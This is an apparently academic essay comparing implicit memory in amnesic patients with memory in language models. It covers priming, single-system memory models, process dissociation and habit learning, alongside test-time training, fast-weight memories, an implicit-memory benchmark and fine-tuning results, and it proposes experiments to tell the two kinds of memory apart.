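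One of the smaller experiments gives some evidence for this. In models with 760 million parameters and texts of 8,000 tokens, the loss was 2.825 without updates and 2.805 with them. With updates, the model therefore gave the correct next token about 2% more probability on average ($e^{0.02} \approx 1.02$). All of the text was still inside the window, so attention could already look up every earlier token, and the updates probably didn't help by restoring lost details. They may have adjusted the model to the topic and style, or made it better in some other way at processing the text in the window.

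If topic and style do account for most of the gain, TTT-E2E may have kept the gist and lost the individual items, unlike amnesic patients. In *Impaired Implicit Memory for Gist Information in Amnesia*, Verfaellie, Page and colleagues showed people sets of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", that all pointed to a theme word missing from the list, such as "sleep". The participants later completed word stems. Amnesic patients showed normal priming for the words they had read, but they had lost some of the gist, as their memory for the missing theme words was impaired whether or not the instructions asked them to recall the list.

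Training is another possible explanation for the poor recall. These were base models, trained to continue web text and books, not to answer questions about what they had read. This can't fully explain the result, because the model with full attention had no such training either and found 99% of the pass-keys. Unlike that model, TTT-E2E has to compress what it reads. Its meta-learning favored updates that lowered the average loss on ordinary text, and a random number that never comes up again has almost no effect on that average. Tandon and colleagues say that compression leaves out details that seem irrelevant, and testers choose pass-keys because they are irrelevant to the surrounding text.

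TTT-E2E's two tests also used different materials. It predicted the text of books but retrieved numbers from filler, whereas the stem experiments used the same words and letters for both tests and changed only the instructions. TTT-E2E might have scored better at recalling the name of a book's main character, because the name helps predict the rest of the book.

A closer counterpart to a priming experiment would be fairly simple to run. Testers could take a book that mentions a rare surname once, early on, and make a second copy that replaces it with an equally rare one. Long after the name had left the window, they would measure how much probability the model gives each name in the same sentence. If the model favored whichever name it had read, the effect would be specific to the item, because both copies have the same topic and style. They could then ask the model for the name directly.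 They would also need to remove any later mentions of the name and other clues to it from the book, and run the windowed model without updates for comparison.

### Fast-Weight Product Key Memory

Some fast weights can recall details. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) describes a fast-weight layer built to retrieve particular facts, such as a name or the value of a variable, from tens of thousands of tokens back.

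The layer has 262,144 slots, each with a key and a value of 512 numbers. For each token, the model computes a query and reads the eight slots with the nearest keys. Comparing the query with every key would be slow, so the layer splits the query in two and compares each half with 512 half-keys. Each pairing of half-keys identifies one slot ($512 \times 512 = 262{,}144$), so the layer finds good matches after about a thousand comparisons.

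Like attention, the layer returns an average of the eight values, weighted by shares $s_i$ that add up to one. It writes by taking a gradient step that moves this average toward a target, changing only the slots it has just read. A write under the delta rule can change a whole matrix, but this one leaves almost all the slots unchanged. The slots still get crowded. On a collection of novels, about 83% of accesses within a stretch of 32,000 tokens went to slots that the layer used more than once.

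The target is the value of the next token, not the current one. If a text contains "8320 is 964876", the layer stores the 9 under a query produced by the words before it, the 6 under a query produced by the 9, and so on. The layer can then retrieve the digits in order in response to a later question about 8320. Removing the next-token target hurt the model's performance more than removing any other feature Zhao and Jones tested.

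The researchers added the layer to small language models, whose basic version had about 112 million parameters, and trained them on sequences of only 4,000 tokens. For the recall test, they hid five items in each text, each with a four-character label and a six-digit number, and then asked for one of the numbers. They used 500 such texts at the basic length and also tested lengths of 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The model wrote to its fast weights after reading the whole text, but not while answering.

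| Times the model read the text | Typical recall, in versions without full attention |
|---|---|
| Once | Often below 10% |
| Twice | Above 50% in many cases |
| Up to four times | Above 70% |

The new model's recall remained robust at 128,000 tokens, 32 times the length used in training. Models with full attention got worse quickly on texts longer than their training texts. Some versions of the new model had a 512-token sliding window, but this covered only about 0.4% of the longest texts, so it could not have supplied most of the answers.

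Poor recall is therefore not inherent in fast weights. But after a single reading, Zhao and Jones's models often recalled poorly, as did TTT-E2E, which read each text only once. The scores are not directly comparable because the models, texts and hidden items all differed. It would be useful to know whether TTT-E2E's recall also improves when it reads a text again.

The arithmetic of writing suggests why rereading helps. If the keys stay put and no other token interferes, one full-strength write closes a fraction $\sum_i s_i^2$ of the gap between what the layer returns and the target. With eight equal shares of one eighth, that is

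$$8 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

After four readings, the layer would have closed $1 - (7/8)^4$, or about 41%, of the gap. If one slot had nearly all of the share, a single reading would close almost all of it. Real writes are messier, but the example shows how a second reading can strengthen a trace that was still too weak to use after the first.

Repetition thus improved performance for this memory but not for the patients of Schnyer and colleagues. The memory was tested by counting correct answers to a direct question, while the patients were tested on speed. Still, this memory seems less like priming in amnesia than TTT-E2E does, because it improves with study and can be used to answer questions about its contents.

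Size alone probably does not explain why one design recalls and the other does not. The 760-million-parameter version of TTT-E2E updates 88 million numbers, far more than it would need for one pass-key. Training fast weights to match keys with values is not enough for recall either. Tandon and colleagues tested a design that does this alongside the same 8,000-token window, and it found 1% of pass-keys at 128,000 tokens. A version of Gated DeltaNet with that window found 7%, the same as the window alone.

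Training also affects whether a model uses such a memory at all. A gate, which is a number between zero and one, sets how much the new layer contributes for each token. When Zhao and Jones added the layer to models that had full attention, training left the gates near zero, presumably because attention already served the same purpose. When they limited attention to the last 512 tokens for 90% of training, the gates opened more. In one version without full attention, a gate near the top of the network opened mainly for rare names, such as those of a company's founders.

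The memory also helped on an indirect test, with hints of memory for particular items. Zhao and Jones let the fast weights carry over from one 4,000-token segment of a long document to the next. This lowered the model's prediction error, and freezing the fast weights raised it again. An ordinary slow-weight memory of the same kind gave a steady advantage through a document, but the fast-weight version's advantage increased suddenly at certain places. Zhao and Jones suspect that the model used something from an earlier segment at these points. A gain from topic or style alone would probably be smoother.

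The layer often lost what it had stored when the subject changed. Zhao and Jones had a model read 4 million tokens from each of six fields in turn, including law, mathematics and medicine, while updating only its fast weights. After reading each field, the model predicted new text from that field better, but the gains often disappeared as it read later fields. By contrast, amnesic patients in the picture-naming experiment still showed priming after a week of everyday life, so what they saw between the two tests had not erased it.

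## Whether a gap between two tests shows two memories

Amnesic patients complete word stems normally but cannot recall the words, and TTT-E2E predicts long texts well but rarely finds a number hidden in them. Each gap could come from two separate memories, or from a single memory that one test detects less reliably than the other.

### One strength and two noisy tests

Berry, Shanks and Henson (2008), in *A unitary signal-detection model of implicit and explicit memory*, turn this idea into a model. Each item in a test has one number, its strength $f$, which tends to be higher if the person has met the item before. Recognition and priming both depend on $f$, but each test adds its own random noise:

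$$J = f + e_r \qquad\qquad T = b - s f + e_p$$

$J$ is the evidence a person uses in a recognition test. If it is above a threshold, she judges that she has seen the item before. $T$ is how long she takes to identify the item, which is shorter for stronger items. The constants $b$ and $s$ set the scale. The noise terms $e_r$ and $e_p$ stand for influences other than memory, such as a lapse of attention. Berry and colleagues assume that priming tests are usually noisier than recognition tests, because priming scores tend to be less consistent.

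Suppose a single memory supports both recognition and priming, and each person gets one score on each test. Studying the items adds 1 unit of strength to both scores, and the noise has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 for recognition and 4 for priming. If amnesia halves the strength, both scores fall by 0.5 units, which is half a standard deviation in recognition but only an eighth of one in priming. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about $15.7/d^2$ people in each group, or 63 for recognition and about 1,000 for priming. A study with 70 patients and 70 controls would therefore probably report that amnesia impairs recognition and spares priming, even though both scores depend on the same weakened memory.

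The same reasoning could explain why thinking about a word's meaning helps recall much more than stem completion.

People also tend to identify a picture faster if they have seen it before, even when they don't recognize it. The model predicts this without a second memory, although the result looks like clear evidence for one. Among students who fail an exam, those who took the course will tend to score higher than those who didn't. Similarly, among items that fall below the recognition threshold, old items tend to be stronger than new ones. For example, suppose old items are 1 unit stronger on average, strength and recognition noise each have a variance of 0.5, and the threshold is halfway between the old and new averages. The old items that people fail to recognize are then about 0.68 units stronger on average than the new items they correctly reject, so they should show about two-thirds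 of the full priming effect.

Some results can't be explained by a single memory strength. For example, thinking of a word oneself, instead of reading it, can improve recognition of the word but reduce priming, so one strength would have to rise and fall at once. Berry and colleagues suggest adding separate strengths for an item's meaning and for its visual or spoken form. Recognition would usually rely more on meaning, and priming more on form. The model would then have more than one memory, but none would be specifically explicit or implicit, because different instructions could make either test rely on either strength.

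### A priming deficit in Korsakoff patients

Berry, Kessels and colleagues, in *A Single-System Model Predicts Recognition Memory and Repetition Priming in Amnesia*, tested the model on 24 healthy people and 24 patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a form of amnesia that often follows severe alcoholism. Studies of amnesia rarely include this many patients. Everyone first judged whether each of 40 pictured objects was bigger than a shoebox. They later saw fragmented pictures of those objects and of 40 new ones. For each picture, they pressed a key to reveal more of it, through up to ten levels, until they could name the object, and then said whether they had seen it before.

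The patients did worse than the healthy group on both tests, scoring 2.69 standard deviations lower on recognition and 0.53 lower on priming. They named old objects 0.35 levels earlier than new ones, compared with 0.68 levels for the healthy group.

If both tests draw on a single memory strength with the same scale, priming should shrink in proportion to recognition. The patients scored 1.00 and the healthy group 2.64 on $d'$, a standard measure of how well people tell old items from new. The patients should therefore have shown 38% of the healthy group's priming, or 0.26 levels. They showed 0.35 levels, which is close to that given the standard error of 0.11.

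However, the evidence for the priming deficit is fairly weak, because the deficit was significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in one direction. By the formula above, reliably detecting a gap of 0.53 standard deviations takes about 56 people per group. A study of five patients and eleven healthy people would detect it only about 15% of the time, so small studies that report normal priming may have missed a real deficit.

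The study also compared the one-strength model with two rivals that Berry, Shanks and colleagues (2012) had defined in *Models of Recognition, Repetition Priming, and Fluency*. In one rival, recognition and priming depend on independent strengths. In the other, the two strengths may be correlated, so an item with a strong explicit memory can tend to have a strong implicit one.

The one-strength model gave the best fit for most people in both groups. The patients named a picture earlier if they later judged it old, whether or not it really was. The one-strength model predicts this, unlike the model with independent strengths. The model with correlated strengths fitted each group's pooled data about as well as the one-strength model, but only when the correlation was 1 and the two strengths were almost equal, which makes it nearly identical to the one-strength model.

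Naming and recognition may also be linked because a patient who names a picture easily takes the ease as a sign that she has seen it before. Berry and colleagues reply that other studies found similar links when they tested priming and recognition in separate blocks.

### Patients who recognize nothing

Defenders of separate systems can explain the priming deficit by supposing that healthy people sometimes recalled the studied pictures and used them to guess the fragments. Berry and colleagues think this is unlikely, because healthy adults in an earlier experiment showed no extra priming even when testers told them whether the next item was one they had studied.

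The one-strength model is harder to reconcile with patients whose recognition is at chance but whose priming is normal, such as the severely amnesic patient E.P. In *Intact conceptual priming in the absence of declarative memory* (2004), five memory-impaired patients studied words such as "tent" and "lemon". Five minutes later, they gave a word they associated with "canvas" or decided whether a lemon is a type of fruit. All five had fully intact priming, but the two with the most severe amnesia performed at chance on matched recognition tests. If both tests drew on one strength and it had fallen to zero, priming should have disappeared as well.

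In 2008, Berry, Shanks and Henson accounted for a similar pattern by assuming that amnesia increases the variability of both memory strength and the threshold for judging it. Recognition can then come close to chance while the average priming effect survives. The Korsakoff study instead attributed its patients' scores mainly to lower memory strength. The model can fit both patterns, but partly because researchers can choose what to assume amnesia changes.

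The Korsakoff study itself calls data like E.P.'s "particularly challenging" for single-system accounts. Three of its patients recognized almost nothing, but their priming averaged 0.59 levels, not far below the healthy group's 0.68. None of the three models clearly fitted these patients' data best.

In *One-trial perceptual learning in the absence of conscious remembering*, Squire, Frascino and colleagues found a gap that is hard to explain by noise alone. They showed people 40 images so degraded that most were hard to identify, and followed half of them with the original picture. Seeing the original once made people much better at naming the degraded version later. Five patients with damage to the hippocampus or a larger area around it gained about as much as eleven healthy people, and still had the benefit more than five months later.

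The researchers then used new images to test recognition after seven days. The patients' $d'$ was 0.7, compared with 2.3 for the healthy group. If a single memory strength determined both recognition and naming, and the same scale applied to both groups, the patients' gain in naming should have been only about 30% of the healthy group's. The two groups' gains were about the same size, and G.P., who had the worst memory of the five patients, gained the most. Five patients are too few to rule out a modest deficit, but a 70% loss should have been visible.

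Brain scans have not settled the dispute. Recognition usually goes with more activity in some regions and priming with less activity in others, but Berry, Shanks and Henson point out that few studies compared the two under matched conditions.

Later behavioral work somewhat supports the single-system view. Lange and Berry (2021), in *Explaining the association between repetition priming and source memory*, found that people tend to show more priming for items whose source they remember correctly. The link persisted when the task prevented people from making recognition judgments.

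Completely independent memories look unlikely on this evidence, and so does a single strength, because of the patients who scored at chance. A model with two correlated strengths could fit all of these results, but it is very hard to refute because it can reproduce anything the other two models can.

### When learning counts as unaware

Claims that people learn things without being aware of them face a similar problem. In 1994 the psychologists David Shanks and Mark St. John proposed two criteria for accepting such a claim.

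The information criterion requires the awareness test to test for knowledge of whatever information produces the performance. Suppose a commuter always slows down in time for a speed camera but cannot say where the camera is. She may have learned to brake at a billboard just before it, and could say so if asked about the billboard.

The sensitivity criterion requires the awareness test to be at least as good at detecting knowledge as the performance test. One vague question at the end of an experiment could miss knowledge that shows up over hundreds of timed responses.

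Researchers can meet the sensitivity criterion by using a direct and an indirect test that differ only in their instructions. If the indirect test then separates old items from new ones better than the direct test does, some of the memory is probably unavailable to awareness. The one-strength model cannot produce this result as long as priming is the noisier test. Merikle and Reingold reported such a result in 1991, but Berry and colleagues could not replicate it.

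Rothermund, Kapinos and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term Contingency Learning Depends on Contingency Awareness*, tested awareness separately for each thing people might have learned. The 110 participants pressed keys to report the color of words on a screen. Each word appeared twice as often in one color as in another, but participants didn't need to notice this to do the task.

People respond faster to a word if they gave the same response the last time they saw it, which can be mistaken for learning the word's usual color. To rule this out, the researchers alternated two sets of words and analyzed only the first time a word appeared in each block, at least a minute after it was last shown. Participants still responded 5 milliseconds faster when a word appeared in its usual color. At the end of the experiment, participants tried to pick each word's usual color from four options.

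| Words | Gain in speed from the usual color |
|---|---|
| Participant picked the right color | 10 ms |
| Participant picked a wrong color | 1 ms (not significant) |

Rothermund and colleagues conclude that long-term learning of this kind draws on knowledge people can state, but they say their data do not prove awareness is necessary, since the effects were small and the link between words and colors was weak. *Being in the Know* (Arunkumar, Rothermund and colleagues, 2022), a similar study, also found that awareness was the reason people learned eye-catching cues better, though it cites earlier experiments that found learning without awareness.

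The one-strength model allows another reading of the 2025 result. If one strength determines both how fast people respond and which color they pick, then sorting words by whether people picked the right color also sorts them by strength. The words whose color people identified correctly would show a larger effect even if awareness played no part.

The awareness test also had a flaw. People picked the right color for 42.4% of words, well above the 25% expected from guessing. But each word appeared only in red and yellow or only in blue and green. Someone who remembered just the color pair could guess between two colors and be right half the time without knowing which was more common.

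The results for TTT-E2E meet neither criterion. Its two tests used different materials, and the direct one may be less sensitive because the model has to get every digit right. For example, if a trace raised the chance of getting each digit of a five-digit number right from 10% to 30%, the model would produce the whole number only about 0.2% of the time ($0.3^5$). The direct test may therefore miss a weak memory, whereas the worry in the human experiments is usually that the indirect test is too noisy.

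### Process dissociation

Healthy people may recall words on purpose even in an indirect test, so the psychologist Larry Jacoby devised process dissociation, a method that tries to separate deliberate recall from automatic influence by making them have opposite effects on people's answers.

People first read a list of words that includes MOTEL. In the inclusion condition, they see MOT and try to complete it with a word from the list, or with the first word that comes to mind if they can't recall one. In the exclusion condition, they must complete it with a word not on the list.

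Let $R$ be the probability that someone recollects the listed word, and $A$ the probability that it comes to mind automatically. Under inclusion, she writes MOTEL if she recollects it, or if she doesn't but it comes to mind anyway. Under exclusion, she writes it only if it comes to mind and she fails to recollect that it was on the list:

$$I = R + A(1 - R) \qquad\qquad E = A(1 - R)$$

Subtracting gives $R = I - E$, and then $A = E/(1 - R)$. If people write the listed word 61% of the time under inclusion and 36% under exclusion, then $R = 0.61 - 0.36 = 0.25$ and $A = 0.36/0.75 = 0.48$. Part of $A$ is guessing, because some people would write MOTEL without having read the list. If 10% would do so, reading the list added 38 percentage points to $A$.

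A score of 36% under exclusion is better evidence of automatic influence than the same score on an ordinary stem test. Someone who recollected the word would have left it out, so deliberate recall lowers the score instead of raising it.

The equations assume that recollection and automatic influence are independent, meaning that a word is no more likely to come to mind automatically if the person also recollects it. Critics dispute this, and a word that is easy to recollect may well come to mind more easily too. The assumption makes no difference to $R$, but it does affect $A$:

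| Assumption | $R$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Words that people recollect never also come to mind automatically | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| The two are independent | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Words that people recollect always also come to mind automatically | 0.25 | 0.61 |

The same two scores are therefore compatible with any automatic influence from 36% to 61%. This range is a serious problem for a study that compares $A$ between patients and healthy people, because the assumption could be nearly right for one group and badly wrong for the other. If patients recollect almost nothing, all three versions give them nearly the same $A$, so most of the uncertainty is about the healthy group.

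### ImplicitMemBench

*IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models for implicit memory. The benchmark has 300 items, divided equally among procedural memory, priming and classical conditioning. Each item gives the model something to learn, then unrelated or misleading material, then a test in which only its first response counts.

In a typical conditioning item, a tool fails every time the user asks the model to "run diagnostics". After a few unrelated questions, the user asks for diagnostics on another server, and the model should switch to a different tool or warn the user. In a procedural item, the model might learn an odd rule, such as a made-up arithmetic operation, and later get a problem that needs it. In a priming item, the model reads either a vivid passage on a theme such as the deep sea or a dry technical passage, and later invents names for an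 unrelated product. A second model judges whether the theme influenced the names.

The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 65.3% overall, while five doctoral students each scored 100%. Models did better at adopting a preference (75.0%) than at holding back a usual behavior (17.6%). On items that required them to stop using jargon, they succeeded 4% of the time.

Qin and colleagues take these scores as evidence that models lack basic mechanisms of implicit memory. But the learning material, the distraction and the test are all in one conversation of roughly 500 tokens. The model can still read everything it is supposed to have learned, like an amnesic patient tested with the word list still in front of her. The benchmark therefore measures whether the model uses information without a reminder. This is useful to know about an assistant, but it is different from testing for memory that the model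 cannot access.

A check by the researchers supports this reading. When they lengthened the distraction from about 200 tokens to about 500, average accuracy on procedural items fell from 58.4% to 50.1%, but at 2,000 tokens it was still 49.5%. If the models had been losing the material, accuracy would probably have kept falling.

The overall score is also hard to interpret, because it averages two accuracy scores with a priming score, which rates how strongly the theme influenced the model. The models' priming scores ranged from about 42 to 52. On the benchmark's scale, 45 to 60 means "strong" influence, and scores above 80 are for answers that the theme has almost completely transformed. DeepSeek-R1's priming score of 49.9 therefore lowers its overall score, even though it counts as strong influence on that scale.

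The benchmark does not pair these tests with a direct one, in which the model must state the rule or name the failing tool, so it cannot show whether a model that kept calling a broken tool knew the tool was broken.

### A proposed test for fast weights

Jacoby's instructions could be the basis of a stricter test for a model with fast weights. The following design is a proposal. A tester gives the model a text that mentions an oboe, then clears the attention cache and keeps the fast weights. In a model like Qwen3.5, this removes the entries that the attention layers could have searched. The tester then gives the cue "a musical instrument" with one of three instructions:

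- Complete: name the first one that comes to mind.
- Recall: name the one in the earlier text, or guess if you can't.
- Avoid: name one that you did not read earlier.

A control copy of the model reads the same text, but the tester resets its fast weights as well as clearing its cache. The control shows how often the model would say "oboe" anyway, and whether an empty cache makes it behave oddly. It gets the same cue and all three instructions, because telling a model to avoid something could push it toward rarer instruments even if it has nothing to avoid.

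The results could look like this, with invented numbers:

| How often the model says "oboe" | Complete | Recall | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast weights reset | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Fast weights kept, and the model can use the memory deliberately | 30% | 79% | 9% |
| Fast weights kept, but the model cannot control their influence | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Jacoby's equations give an $R$ of 0.70 for the second row and 0 for the third, and an $A$ of 0.30 for both. The third row would most closely match priming in amnesia.

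A model that keeps saying "oboe" when told to avoid it may be bad at following that instruction. The tester can check by repeating the test with the cache intact. If the model then avoids the word, it can follow the instruction, and its earlier failure had another cause.

The fast weights might also return "oboe" without any indication that it came from the text. The model would then have access to the word but not its source, so it could not tell which word to avoid. Asking the model whether "oboe" was in the text, and asking the same about instruments that were not, would help distinguish this from a failure of control.

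In some ways this experiment would be easier to run on a model than on a person. Trying to recall a word changes a person's memory before the next test, but a tester can save the model's fast weights after the reading and load the same copy for each instruction. The tester can also measure the probability of "oboe" directly instead of counting answers, which removes much of the noise that Berry and colleagues worry about. The instructions should be short and equal in length, because the model also writes them to its fast weights, which could overwrite part of what the tester wants to measure.

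A gap between the scores could still come from a single memory strength that affects the two tests by different amounts. To check for this, the tester could vary how the memory becomes strong or weak. Suppose a model reads one text once, just before the test, and another text four times, followed by a long stretch of unrelated material. If one strength underlies both tests, texts that score the same under the "complete" instruction should also score the same under "recall". If the recall scores differ reliably, one strength is not enough to explain them.

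TTT-E2E would need a slightly different procedure because its attention layers can always look up the last 8,000 tokens. The tester could add enough filler to push the text mentioning the oboe out of that window. The tester could give the control model the same filler, but keep its weight updates switched off until that text had left the window.

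## Skills and habits learned without remembering the lessons

Priming can follow a single glance at a word or picture, but habits and skills develop gradually with practice. The improvement shows when people do the task, whether or not they can describe what they learned. Amnesic patients can also learn this way, though sometimes they can apply the learning only to the kind of task they practiced.

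### Mirror drawing and mirror reading

In the 1950s Brenda Milner visited H.M., whom surgery had left unable to form new explicit memories. She brought two learning tasks, one of which was a maze with 28 choice points. In her autobiography, published by the Society for Neuroscience, she writes that H.M. could not learn the maze because by the time he reached the end he had forgotten the beginning.

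*Early Clues to the Cerebral Organization of Memory* (Milner, 2022) describes the other task, mirror drawing. H.M. had to trace a line all the way around a five-pointed star, staying between its two outlines, while seeing the star and his hand only in a mirror. Most people's hands go the wrong way at the points of the star until they have practiced. H.M. made 30 attempts over three days, and his errors fell along a normal learning curve.

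Each day he did not remember doing the task before. After the last attempt he remarked that he would have expected it to be difficult, "but it seems I've done pretty well." He could see how well he had drawn and could tell that the task was hard, but he could not explain his success because he did not know that he had practiced.

Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) report in *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease* that H.M. still had the mirror-tracing skill after a year. Their patients with amnesia or Alzheimer's disease remembered little about the practice but learned as well as healthy people did. The patients also performed normally on a different pattern, so they had learned something general about drawing in a mirror as well as the movements for one shape.

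Neal Cohen and Larry Squire found much the same for reading in 1980. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff’s Syndrome* describes their experiment, in which eight amnesic patients and six other people read aloud from cards that showed three nouns in mirror writing. They did this on three consecutive days and again 13 weeks later. Only half of the cards were repeated. Everyone got faster at both kinds, but improved more steeply on the repeated cards. The patients must have become better at reading mirror writing itself, because memory for particular words can't explain their gain on cards they had never seen. Squire and Wixted add that the patients learned at a normal rate, though they remembered the task and the words poorly.

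These findings leave open whether a skill needs some explicit knowledge. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that H.M. heard and used verbal instructions every time he did the mirror drawing, even though he later forgot doing so. Explicit knowledge of what to do may therefore have been part of every session. That knowledge does not explain why he drew better on the third day than on the first, since he had the instructions on both days.

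### Eight pairs of objects

Even healthy people struggle to say what they are learning when they learn to ski, and Milner observes that analyzing a tennis stroke tends to make it worse. So we learn little from amnesic patients' inability to describe a motor skill. Squire's laboratory got more informative results in 2005 with a task that healthy people normally learn as a set of facts.

The patients, E.P. and G.P., had large lesions of the medial temporal lobe and no capacity for explicit memory. In each trial they chose between two objects. There were eight pairs, and in each pair the same object was always correct. Healthy people soon remember which object is correct. E.P. and G.P. also learned, but it took them many weeks.

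| | E.P. | G.P. |
|---|---|---|
| Training sessions | 36 | 28 |
| Correct choices at first | 45% | 55% |
| Correct choices at the end | 85% | 92.5% |
| Same objects in new pairs | 85% | 75% |
| All 16 objects to sort at once | 56.3% | 50% |

At the start of each session, neither patient could describe the task, the instructions or the objects. When E.P. talked about how he chose, he pointed to his head and said it was in there somehow "and the hand goes for it."

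The researchers questioned the patients before a session, and the patients then made choices that drew on what they had kept from earlier sessions. Anything they had known and forgotten by then could not have helped them, so what lasted from week to week must have been in some other form. This partly answers the objection that the patients knew the answers while they were choosing and forgot them afterwards.

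The sorting test addresses the possibility that the patients worked out the right answers again in each session and used them for a few minutes. The researchers put all 16 objects out together and asked the patients to separate the correct ones from the others. Someone who knows that a toy truck is correct can pick it out of 16 objects as well as out of two. E.P. placed only 9 of the 16 correctly and G.P. placed 8, about what guessing would produce. Sixteen choices give a rough measure, but if E.P. had kept his 85% accuracy and each choice was independent, he would have scored 9 or lower less than 1% of the time.

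Putting the objects in new pairs lowered scores much less. E.P.'s score did not drop, and G.P.'s dropped by 17.5 percentage points. The patients had therefore learned something about each object, not just how the eight original pairs looked. They could use this knowledge to choose between two objects, but not to sort the whole set.

Two other patients, H.M. and P.N., both severely amnesic, showed little or no learning on a similar task with ten pairs of objects (Hood, Postle and Corkin, 1999, *An evaluation of the concurrent discrimination task*). Healthy people learned it quickly by deliberately remembering the answers. Monkeys with damage to the medial temporal lobe learn such tasks normally, and Hood and colleagues concluded that people, unlike monkeys, probably cannot learn them by habit.

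The results from E.P. and G.P. contradict that conclusion as a general rule, but they don't explain why H.M. failed. E.P. and G.P. improved so slowly that researchers who stopped too early would have seen no learning. Since two patients learned and two did not, it is also possible that some people can learn this way and others can't. Milner's broader point, that people and monkeys may solve the same task by different means, holds either way. Healthy people remember the answers, and a slower process may be visible only in patients who can't.

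### A sentence learned as a habit

Habits can also be verbal. In 2002, Squire's laboratory reported trying to teach E.P. three-word sentences, such as "venom caused fever", in 24 study sessions over 12 weeks. He learned slowly and much less than healthy people, but he became better at supplying the last word when given the first two.

He never referred to the earlier sessions. He gave no sign of thinking that his answers were right, and he was as confident about the wrong ones as the correct ones. When the researchers replaced the middle word with a synonym, making the cue something like "venom induced", he could no longer supply the ending, though someone who had learned a fact about venom would hardly have noticed the change.

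E.P. answered questions with the right words, as people do when they use explicit memory. Only his unvarying confidence and his failure with the synonym showed that he wasn't using it. The same caution applies to a language model, because all its responses are in words. If it completes a sentence correctly, it may have learned the fact or only which words usually come next.

H.M. again learned less than E.P. did. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* describes an attempt to teach him eight rare words, including "quotidian" and "manumit", by having him read each word and its definition aloud. Healthy people needed about 7 trials. H.M. had learned none of the words after 20, when the researchers stopped. They extrapolated that he would have needed 335, which is at least compatible with E.P.'s very slow progress. H.M.'s task was harder in one respect, because he had to know what the words meant,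 while E.P. only had to complete a fixed phrase.

### Facts learned by fine-tuning

E.P. and G.P. needed a great deal of repetition to learn without explicit memory, could use what they learned only in roughly the format they had practiced, and had no sense of having learned anything. Skill at mirror tracing, by contrast, carries over to new patterns. A language model's weights can also change through practice, and that learning may or may not have each of these features.

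The best evidence on format comes from fine-tuning, which changes a finished model's slow weights by training it further on a small set of new texts. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on a statement like "B's mother is A" could not say who A's son was. They called this failure the reversal curse. Models can readily answer such questions when the statement is in the prompt.

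*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of learning more carefully. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model now several generations old, the same invented facts either through fine-tuning or in its prompt. One test reused Berglund's made-up celebrities. For some of them, the training text always put the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington" followed by "the director of" a certain film. The test gave the description and compared the probabilities the model assigned to four names.

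The model was nearly always right when the texts were in its prompt, but almost never right after fine-tuning, far below the 25% it would have scored by guessing. The training set also included other celebrities whose descriptions sometimes came before their names, which put those names in the position of an answer. The fine-tuned model always chose names like these, whatever the description was.

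This looks like a habit overriding knowledge, and it makes the score a poor measure of what the weights contained. The model could have had a weak link from the film to Barrington that a stronger tendency overrode every time. The other tests gave less extreme results.

| What the model had to do | After fine-tuning | With the facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Name a celebrity from the description | Almost always wrong | Almost always right |
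| Reverse a comparison between two nonsense things | Worse | Better, by a smaller margin |
| Draw a conclusion from two statements | Somewhat above chance | Much better |
| Reverse a fact that belongs to a larger body of facts | Above chance | Better |
| Infer the properties of a category from one fact about it | Poor | Hardly better |

Facts that belong to a larger body of knowledge are a partial exception to the reversal curse. Lampinen and colleagues took a network of facts about 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense ones, and created 2,200 short documents from the result. A model fine-tuned on these documents could reverse some of the facts. The researchers suggest that it inferred the reversed facts from related ones. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have been trained on "eagles have wings", which can help it infer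 that eagles are birds.

They also had a model read the training texts in its prompt and write down what followed from them, including the reversed statements, and then added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set worked much better than fine-tuning on the original texts alone, and in many cases better than putting the original texts in the prompt. So the weights can hold a fact in both directions if the training covers both. The equivalent for E.P. would have been to practice "fever" as a cue for "venom" too.

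A fine-tuned model probably copes with rewording better than E.P., who failed when a single word changed. Lampinen and colleagues used rephrased questions to check that the model had learned the network of facts, so they expected it to handle new wording. Healthy people also show direction effects. Most know the alphabet well and can say at once which letter follows P, but have to think about which letter comes before it. A reversal failure therefore doesn't show by itself that a memory is implicit.

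We can learn little about repetition from this experiment, because Lampinen and colleagues were not looking for the smallest number of examples that would work. They generally fine-tuned for 200 to 1,000 steps with 8 or 16 examples per step, so the model processed between 1,600 and 16,000 examples, counting repeats.

They did not test for anything like a sense of having learned either. E.P.'s case suggests asking a fine-tuned model how sure it is of each answer and checking whether it is surer of the correct ones. If it isn't, it would resemble E.P. in this respect. If it is, that still wouldn't mean the model has access to the source of its knowledge.

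### A skill kept in fast weights

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAAST*, describe a method that puts a skill into fast weights and then throws away the examples that taught it. An existing model turns each example into a key and a value. To classify images, for instance, the key is the model's internal representation of a picture and the value is its representation of the correct label. The method then finds the matrix $W$ that comes closest, over all the examples together, to turning each key into its value:

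$$\min_W \lVert KW - V \rVert^2$$

The rows of $K$ are the keys and those of $V$ are the values. This is ordinary linear regression, so a formula gives the answer in one pass, without gradient steps. The method can then delete the keys and values and keep only $W$. In a language model, the researchers also train a small connecting layer beforehand, but it stays fixed while the model learns a new task.

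Suppose three film reviews all have the key 1 and the labels +1, +1 and −1, for two good reviews and a bad one. The best $W$ is the average, 1/3. With thirty reviews, of which twenty are good and ten bad, $W$ is also 1/3. So the matrix stores the average label, but not the number of reviews or any individual review. FAAST keeps a running count of examples so that it can average in new batches, but it stores that count outside the matrix.

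When the method computes $W$, it also deliberately drops patterns in the keys that have little support in the examples, because fitting them could mean memorizing noise. A review that resembles no other could therefore leave almost no trace. This suits a memory for skills, which should keep what the examples have in common, but it would be a serious defect in a memory for events.

Bao and colleagues tested the method on GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, by having it judge whether film reviews were positive or negative.

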